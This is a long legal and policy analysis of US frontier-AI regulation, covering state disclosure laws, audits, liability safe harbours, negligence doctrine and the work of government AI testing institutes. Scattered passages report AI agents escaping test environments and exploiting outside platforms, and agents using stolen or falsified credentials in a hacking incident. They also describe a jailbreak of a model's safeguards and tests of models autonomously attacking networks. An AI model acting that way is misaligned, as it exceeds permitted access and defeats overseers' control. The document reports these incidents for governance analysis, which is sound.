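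The Illinois clause could matter more to NIST than anything in SB 53. If NIST published guidance on managing catastrophic risk that Illinois considered as strict as its own law, a developer could follow that guidance instead of the state's rules on frameworks. A developer that did so would break Illinois law if it departed from the guidance. The AI RMF would be a poor candidate because its users choose which parts to adopt, while the Illinois rules are binding. AI 800-1 is closer in subject but is still a draft.

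### New York's change of course

New York's legislature first passed a law with a stronger rule. As it stood in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, favoured this approach because it gave the public recourse against a company that failed to protect them.

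Unlike SB 53, New York's original text would have let the state challenge a developer that made weak promises and kept them. Suppose a developer's framework provides for two engineers to spend an afternoon on security before each release, and they always do. Under SB 53, the developer has complied with its framework. Under New York's original text, the state could have argued that an afternoon was not a reasonable protection for a model that could help someone build a weapon, citing NIST's guidance and rival companies' practices as evidence of what was reasonable.

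Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it. The amendments brought the text much closer to SB 53, so companies that operate in both states can use one framework for both. They also dropped the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, under which a court could have judged whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Courts may still consider that question in negligence suits. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and the amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

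### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, addresses a different weakness of California's approach. A developer that quietly breaks its framework may never face consequences, because the state has no routine way to find out. Starting in 2028, SB 315 requires large frontier developers in Illinois to undergo an independent audit every year.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, two years after Illinois's are due to start. A California Assembly analysis explained that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

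TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to the Illinois bill because auditors would be judging safety without established national standards. The objection has some merit. An auditor examining a defence contractor can work through the 320 points in NIST's assessment guide for SP 800-171, but no such list exists for deciding whether a frontier model is safe. One audit firm might accept a two-week test by a red team, while another might require three months. Developers would then have an incentive to hire the more lenient firm, and the public would learn very little from a clean audit report.

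Supporters of audits reply by comparing them to financial audits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects independent AI auditors to investigate and verify as financial accounting firms do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed standards that the company didn't write, and TechNet could fairly say that AI lacks such standards.

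Even without a national safety standard, an auditor can usefully check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. This is a different task from judging whether the promise was adequate. If a framework provides for six weeks of outside testing, an auditor can ask for the contract, the dates and the report. That requires access and honesty, but it does not require agreement about how safe a model should be.

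Defence contractors' self-assessments have been unreliable, which shows why this kind of check is worthwhile. TechNet's objection is much stronger against an auditor who declares a model safe than against this kind of check.

Audits of this kind are less useful when the developer's framework is vague. An auditor can check almost nothing in a promise to "draw on the AI RMF where appropriate". Annual audits may even encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since an outsider will check any precise commitment every year. To prevent this, Illinois would need a rule about how specific a framework has to be, or a federal standard that it could accept instead.

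California has meanwhile started to regulate third-party AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported two new laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety and risks of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

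Standards for auditors are easier to write than standards for models. A state can forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they examine even if it doesn't know how to measure a model's ability to help build a weapon. But an honest, independent auditor may still use poor methods. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers in October as still learning what the job involves and its pitfalls, although California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory.

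### Calls for standards set by the state

Defenders of the disclosure model see it as a way to begin regulating while knowledge is limited. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to avoid this dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Governments learn from this and can write better rules later.

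*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing a fixed pass mark into a statute. It is a weaker argument against rules that an agency could revise every year, or against simply requiring developers to describe their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

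Singer and colleagues describe a disclosure model in which verification matters as much as trust. So far, verification is less developed. SB 53 gives developers duties from the first day but doesn't require outside assessments. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, as the report discloses.

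ARI wants a federal law to go further by giving agencies the power to start a formal process for setting standards and then hold companies to them. The standards could draw on best practices that emerge from the companies' own commitments, including minimum safety measures. This would solve much of the problem with "industry-consensus best practices", because an agency would decide which practices qualified and publish them. In the earlier example of five developers, three always hire outside testers, and the agency could require the other two to do the same. Detailed company frameworks would help, because the agency would draw on them to write the standards.

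The drawback is that developers would know that if they described an expensive safeguard in their frameworks, the agency might later make it compulsory. That would suit a company that wanted to force its competitors to bear the same cost, but it could discourage others from experimenting in public.

California's government has moved towards binding standards. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his office announced recommendations for a much stricter system. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) first proposes that the "state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would have to have their models independently tested during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency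 and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with four outside experts, including a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom accused the federal government of allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. The same criticism applies to SB 53, because it lets each company write the standard it must meet.

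If California adopted the first proposal, it would have to decide matters that SB 53 leaves to developers, such as how long a red team should work and how strongly model weights should be protected. It could use NIST's answers only where they exist. The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

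## Defences, presumptions and the standard of care in court

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer ignore outside standards, provided it describes its approach to them truthfully. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies a reason to adopt such a standard. The Act bans certain uses of AI, but a company that breaks a ban can sometimes escape liability, and one way to do so depends on following a framework from NIST or a similar body.

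### The Texas defence

TRAIGA's bans are narrow. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Most of the other bans on private companies in *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, the chapter of Texas law that contains these rules, also depend on intent. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of helping someone make a nerve agent would probably not violate any of the bans.

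Under section 552.105, a court can't hold a defendant liable because somebody else misused its system. Nor can it hold a defendant liable for a violation that the defendant discovered through:

- feedback from someone who believed that a violation had occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines from a state agency; or
- an internal review process, if the defendant also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework.

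Any defendant in a suit under this section, whether developer or deployer, can use the clause on internal review. It would have to show that its own review process uncovered the violation and that it substantially complied with a suitable framework. The chapter doesn't assign the burden of proof, but defendants normally have to prove their own defences. The chapter also doesn't define "substantially". NIST's profile contains just over 200 suggested actions, and a court would have to decide whether a company that had taken, say, 120 of them had substantially complied.

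Lawyers describe this defence differently. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in its own right, and Fryc also describes it as a defence for companies that comply. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted* instead makes the defence depend on the company discovering the violation, which fits the wording of the statute better. On that reading, a company that has followed NIST's profile closely but never noticed its violation has no defence.

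The framework also matters less than these summaries suggest. A company that finds a violation through a red-team exercise or a customer's complaint escapes liability even if nobody there has read a NIST document. Read literally, the clause on feedback might also cover the attorney general's notice of a violation, since the attorney general is a person who believes that one has occurred. A court would probably reject that reading, because every defendant receives such a notice and the state could then never win.

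A company can use the defence without fixing the violation, but under a separate rule, fixing it can prevent a lawsuit. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

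The defence works only against the state. TRAIGA gives private individuals no right to sue, and its defences apply only to "an action under this section", so they wouldn't help a company if an injured customer sued it for negligence. They also give some protection against the state agencies that license professions and businesses, because an agency can add its own sanctions only after the company "has been found in violation".

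TRAIGA also contains a rebuttable presumption that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". The company doesn't have to follow any framework to benefit from it. But none of the bans requires reasonable care, so it's hard to see what the presumption achieves. It may be left over from an earlier, broader draft.

### Colorado's requirement and its repeal

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, relied more heavily on outside frameworks. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Organisations that deployed such systems had to run a risk management programme aligned with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could also use a programme consistent with the AI RMF to demonstrate reasonable care. The Act also made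 compliance with a framework part of an affirmative defence, which was stricter than Texas's.

| | Texas | Colorado, as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use the defence | Any defendant in a suit by the attorney general | Developers, deployers and "other persons" in a suit by the attorney general |
| How the company found the violation | Feedback, testing, state guidelines or internal review | Feedback that it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review |
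| Whether it had to fix the violation | No | Yes |
| When it needed a framework | Only if it relied on internal review | Always |

Suppose a company's red team discovers that an employee deliberately set up a hiring tool to reject older applicants. In Texas the discovery alone would protect the company from the state's penalties. In Colorado the company would also have had to fix the tool and prove that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

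Deployers already had to adopt a framework, so the defence mostly rewarded them for obeying the law. It gave developers more of a reason to adopt one, because they had no such duty.

No company used the Colorado defence, because the state replaced the Act before it took effect. The governor set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the group's mid-March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, as LawFuel reports, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The new law removed the required risk programmes and their references to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences.

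SB 26-189 instead regulates automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It requires transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

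Cost was the main complaint against the original Act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation with critics who expected significant burdens on business, and reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid Colorado. The Act was also challenged in court. xAI sued on 9 April to block it on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. The state's attorney general then confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the Act that summer, and an executive order from President Trump challenging state AI laws added to the uncertainty, according to Lowenstein Sandler. But the working group had published its proposal several weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't explain why the group dropped the references to NIST and ISO. The group most likely dropped them because the law would no longer include a required risk programme or a general duty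 of care, and so had much less need for a standard to define them.

### New devices in state bills

Some of the bills in Fryc's review would give standards a different legal effect. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a developer or deployer that follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 conforms with the statute, much as EU law does for companies that follow listed standards. Deployers could also get a rebuttable presumption by using another standard "of similar rigor". New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate acceptable standards in advance, whereas Texas leaves the courts to decide which frameworks count as "recognised".

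Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting companies from product liability suits, including those by injured people. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet on its intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-team results. The data sheet is useful because an official could compare it with what later went wrong. But "industry best practices" is as vague here as in SB 53, and under these bills an injured person's right to compensation could depend on it.

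### Negligence and The T.J. Hooper

Even when no statute names a standard, voluntary documents can serve as evidence in court. In a negligence suit, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. Lawyers on both sides often use industry practice to show what reasonable care would have been.

The classic American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale and lost a barge each. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather forecasts, although the master of another tow had heard a forecast and taken shelter. The tugs' owners pointed out that most tug companies didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often a good measure of reasonable care, but held that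 a whole industry may lag behind. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Hand's ruling prevented tug owners from setting their own legal standard by all refusing to buy radios. By the same reasoning, if every frontier AI developer gave its red team two days, a court could still decide that two days was too short, especially if longer tests cost little and were known to work.

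Courts treat published standards in a similar way. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a child had been hurt on a school playground, and the trial judge had kept federal playground safety guidelines from the jury. South Carolina's Court of Appeals held that this was a mistake, since evidence of industry standards is "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". Like NIST's AI documents, the guidelines came from a federal agency and were voluntary. In a 2012 suit against Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida wrote that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive", are admissible.

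Compliance with a standard isn't conclusive proof of reasonable care, partly because a standard's drafters can't foresee every situation, and a company may know of a danger they never considered. Many standards also describe a minimum that a large group of companies could agree on, and reasonable care may require more. Departing from a voluntary standard doesn't prove negligence either, because a different precaution may have worked just as well. A binding safety regulation usually carries more weight. In many states, breaking one is negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

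Fryc goes further and writes that courts already rely on the AI RMF and similar documents when they decide how careful a company had to be. The cases cited don't support such a strong claim, because they concern playgrounds, cruise ships, vehicles and other ordinary products. Fryc cites the one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as an example of plaintiffs treating a chatbot as a defective product. The cases make it likely that courts will admit NIST's documents as evidence, but a developer can't predict from them how much weight a jury will give those documents.

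### Defective products and punitive damages

Under strict liability, even a careful maker can be liable for a defective product. Fryc expects AI systems to fall under strict liability, although the courts haven't settled the question. Most states let juries in strict liability cases hear evidence about industry standards, but a minority don't. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a case about a scaffold, Pennsylvania's Superior Court excluded this evidence because the issue was the scaffold itself, not how careful the company had been.

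Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 should carry more weight in a negligence case, where the company's conduct is the issue, than in a strict liability case. Both describe how a company should manage risk, and a company could follow both and still release a defective chatbot. A standard for scaffolds, by contrast, can set a load that the platform must bear, and a scaffold that bears it is probably strong enough. Fryc's suggestion that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases about AI therefore seems too optimistic.

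Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad behaviour. They often treat compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith, but Fryc lists three cases in which compliance was not decisive. General Motors had resisted a safer design for economic reasons, DaimlerChrysler knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or fix it, and the tyre maker Uniroyal Goodrich knowingly endangered people.

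The DaimlerChrysler case, *Flax* (2008), is particularly relevant to AI developers. Under NIST's MEASURE 1.1, a company documents the risks it chooses not to measure. That is good management, but if a developer recorded such a risk and then released the model without a warning, the record would be strong evidence against the developer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

These arguments could matter in lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida's June 2026 suit includes negligence and product liability claims over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Published standards could serve as evidence on both claims.

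California's suit over the Hugging Face attack rests on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) describes claims about misleading safety statements, the use of stolen or falsified credentials by OpenAI's agents, and developing powerful models without safeguards "commensurate to the level of risk". None of these claims depends on a published standard. In the complaint's introduction, the Attorney General of California judges OpenAI against its own policies and public assurances, and against what it allegedly knew about its models, without mentioning NIST or ISO.

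Standards could still serve as evidence. A judge deciding whether safeguards were "commensurate" with a risk needs something to compare them with. The closest match is NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which recommends letting agents connect only to approved network addresses. But NIST published it in October, three months after the attack. Courts generally judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so the document could at most help show that such a precaution was practical.

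Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California had concluded the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI might use this in its defence, because California courts won't apply the Unfair Competition Law to conduct that another statute clearly permits. The argument looks weak, because even if SB 53 didn't require a report, that is different from permitting a developer to run dangerous tests without adequate safeguards.

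Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Although made to the press and not as a legal defence, this statement resembles the tug owners' argument in *The T.J. Hooper*. A court could find that all the labs should have done better, even if every one of them loses control of its agents from time to time.

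The possible fines are modest. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. It could also count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order, which would probably matter much more to the company.

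### One injury under three regimes

A hypothetical chatbot has a "dare" mode. In January a product manager secretly instructs it to urge users to hurt themselves, for example by holding a hand over a flame, because dares keep people on the app. In February a user badly burns a hand. In March the company's regular internal review uncovers the instructions, and staff delete them the same day. The company has taken about three-quarters of the actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile, but it did not test dare mode before launch.

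In Texas the attorney general sues, and the court accepts that the manager's intent counts as the company's. The company argues that it cured the violation by deleting the instructions. The state replies that a burn can't be undone, so the violation was incurable and the penalty should be at least $80,000. But the company found the violation through internal review, and carrying out three-quarters of NIST's actions may well count as substantial compliance. If the court agrees, the company owes the state nothing. The missing test matters only if it leads the court to find that the company's compliance wasn't substantial.

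Now suppose another state requires chatbot companies to take reasonable care, and presumes they did if they followed NIST's profile. The company proves it followed the profile, so the state has to rebut the presumption. In some courts the presumption disappears once the state produces credible evidence against it, while in others the state has to convince the court that the company was careless. Either way, the manager's instructions and the untested launch would probably be enough to rebut it. The presumption would matter more if the company had kept few records and the state couldn't find out who had written the instructions.

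At common law, the injured user sues the company for negligence. The company shows the jury its work on NIST's profile. The user's lawyer points to MEASURE 2.6 of the AI RMF, which has companies demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it, and asks why nobody tested dare mode. The jury would probably find the company negligent and could well add punitive damages, because a manager had deliberately encouraged users to hurt themselves.

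The user could bring the same negligence suit in Texas, because TRAIGA's defence doesn't apply to it. A product liability safe harbour like those in the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills might block part of such a suit, and the user could then have to pay for the treatment.

### Whether safe harbours are a good bargain

The best argument for safe harbours is that they give companies certainty. Under negligence law, a company may learn what reasonable care required only after somebody gets hurt, and juries in two states can disagree about the same precaution. With a named standard, the company knows beforehand what to work towards. This helps small companies most, because they can't afford to have lawyers study every new case.

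A safe harbour can also encourage companies to adopt a standard that would otherwise cost them money for little visible return. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-171. The strength of the incentive depends on how much liability the law removes. Texas removes little, because few companies set out to break TRAIGA's bans and those that do can often cure the violation within 60 days. The product liability bills would remove much more, so they would create a stronger incentive and a greater risk for the public.

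Opponents worry that companies will produce paperwork without improving safety. The defence contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score on SP 800-171 before government auditors gave it a negative one. Compliance with the AI RMF would be even easier to exaggerate because the framework has no fixed requirements. A company could pay a consultant to write risk policies, hold the required meetings and claim the legal benefit without making its models any safer.

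Even honest compliance may not make a product safe, and a safe harbour would then shift the cost of an accident from the company to the injured person. It would also prevent courts from demanding a better precaution than the industry had chosen, as Hand did for the tugs. In all three of Fryc's cases on punitive damages, the manufacturer had followed industry standards. If compliance had been a complete defence, none of them would have had to answer for the dangers they allegedly knew about.

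A complete defence is therefore hard to justify when the standards are as loose as NIST's current AI documents. A rebuttable presumption is better, because it gives a careful company an advantage in court but still lets an injured person show that the company's precautions were inadequate. Legislators could reduce the risk further by requiring an outside check of compliance and by denying protection to companies that knew about a serious danger and did nothing. Both conditions would make the protection less certain, but mainly for companies that had not complied or had ignored a known danger.

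## What government AI security institutes do and what force their findings have

Legislators who want an outside check on frontier developers need qualified people to do it, and few auditors could tell whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent. Some governments now employ people who can try to assess such risks. The US CAISI and UK AISI test the most capable models, often before release, and tell the developers what they find. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model, fix a weakness or delay a launch.

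### From agreement to guidance

An institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and a developer that declines breaks no law. The American institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). If a company publishes its model's weights, however, an institute can download them and test the model without asking.

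The developer then gives the testers access, and the kind of access limits what they can learn. If they see only the finished product, they can judge its safeguards but may learn little about what someone who stole the model could do without them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to both its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power and technical staff to work with them.

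Testers examine what a model can do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

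Institutes share most of their results privately with the developer. This is probably where they have the most influence, because a developer can fix a weakness more easily before anyone else exploits it. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reports, in the only account available to the public, that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

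An institute may also publish its findings, and its staff turn what they learn into guidance, such as NIST's drafts on benchmarks and on measuring uplift. Guidance takes the longest to produce, but it is the easiest part of the work for a law to use, because a statute can tell developers to consider a published document but can't sensibly refer to a private conversation between a tester and a company.

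### CAISI

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The centre tests models and writes guidelines. According to NIST, it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The centre does this with few resources. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, puts the centre's budget for fiscal 2026 at $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. Chris Fall became its director in April 2026 and resigned three months later. MeriTalk counted this as the second change of leadership in three months and reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime. In November ABC News still described it as a "tiny" division without a permanent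 leader.

The centre has also lost some control over what it publishes. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help the whole research field and asked two White House officials to let the centre publish as much as possible.

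Despite the pause, the centre later published reports on two Chinese models. By November, however, the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift released later that month was guidance and didn't evaluate a particular model. In a story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

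These reporting lines could affect how much weight the centre's findings carry. A court or state regulator might treat a NIST evaluation as neutral evidence because NIST doesn't sell or regulate anything. If White House staff can influence which results the centre publishes, opposing lawyers will ask whether they did, and it will be hard to tell why the centre has published nothing about a particular model.

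### UK AISI

Britain's government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, from a frontier AI taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

UK AISI does much the same testing as CAISI and also depends on developers' cooperation. American developers such as Anthropic give it access even though it is part of a foreign government. But CAISI, unlike UK AISI, is part of NIST, the standards body that wrote the AI RMF. An American law that tells developers to consider "NIST guidance" therefore covers CAISI's documents, but it covers UK AISI's only if it mentions them separately or if they count as "best practices".

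### What the institutes found in two Chinese models

CAISI assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Its report compares the model with earlier American and Chinese models, using CAISI's own tests and results reported by Z.ai. CAISI made the comparison with item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school examinations that accounts for the difficulty of each question, so a model gets more credit for solving problems that most others fail.

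In July the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2.

In another test, the model attacked a simulated company network. It started with a foothold inside and had to complete a long series of steps, which included compromising the system that the company used to build its software and finally stealing data. TechInformed reports these results:

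| Model | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 |

The step counts understate the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. In earlier tests, four publicly available models with closed weights had completed the whole attack, the best in seven of its ten attempts and the second best in six. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

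Moonshot didn't have to act on the results, and even a willing developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The results are more useful to others, such as a company deciding how quickly to repair its network or an agency choosing a model.

An American developer that received the same result under a testing agreement wouldn't have to respond to CAISI either. But the finding could matter under other laws. Suppose a large frontier developer in California promises in its frontier AI framework to add certain safeguards to any model that can attack a company network by itself. If CAISI found that a new model could do this, the attorney general would have good evidence that the promise applied. In a negligence suit, a warning from a government laboratory would make it very hard for the developer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

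### H.R. 9363

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would give the American centre a basis in statute but no power over developers. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The centre would also support voluntary standards and assess whether developers were adopting them.

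The bill gives the centre's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The director could publish the centre's evaluations but wouldn't have to. Information from developers would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre would need their consent to make it public.

The bill's most important limit is that no federal, state, local or tribal government could use this information to regulate a developer's activity related to it. For example, a developer might give the centre an internal memo showing that its model helped novices make a nerve agent, then release the model without the safeguards it promised in its framework. California's attorney general would probably be unable to use the centre's copy of the memo to enforce SB 53, although the state and the developer could dispute whether a lawsuit counts as regulation.

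Read literally, the limit applies to any information that a developer has shared with the centre, so it might protect the memo even if the attorney general got a copy elsewhere. A company could then put damaging documents beyond regulators' reach by sending them to the centre first. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by protecting only the centre's copy, but Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the bill. The bill also leaves unclear whether the limit covers test results, which the centre produces itself but only because the developer has provided the model.

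The limit doesn't mention private lawsuits. A person injured by an attack could still ask a court to make the developer produce the memo.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026 and sent it to the full House. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's reported budget, and let the centre hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay. The section creating the centre would expire after five years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising the annual amount to $100 million and letting the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed, but withdrew both amendments. The committee added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

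### Executive Order 14409

While Congress considered the civilian centre, President Trump gave the main role in testing hacking ability to an intelligence agency. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

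Under this process, the director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But a developer can check its own records against California's threshold, while it may not know the federal one until the government discloses it.

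The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems before the public release. The 30-day limit covers only the time before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

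An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Both the draft and the final order ruled out a similar approval requirement for AI. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

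Section 3(c) governs only how officials may read that section of the order. It doesn't take away their powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House had no plans to release it to anyone else (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

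Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from the order. The framework should contain a procedure for deciding whether a model is covered, and rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders while the government has access. It covers tests of hacking ability, but Rozen couldn't learn which measurements the government would use or how it would report results (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. If so, developers that worked with CAISI may notice little change.

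There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a published test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to pass it. But this doesn't explain why the government also hides the confidentiality rules and the criteria for choosing partners. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "black-boxed" and objects that outsiders can't learn who the trusted partners are or how the government evaluates models. Nolan (2026) reports complaints from smaller AI companies and critics' fears that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

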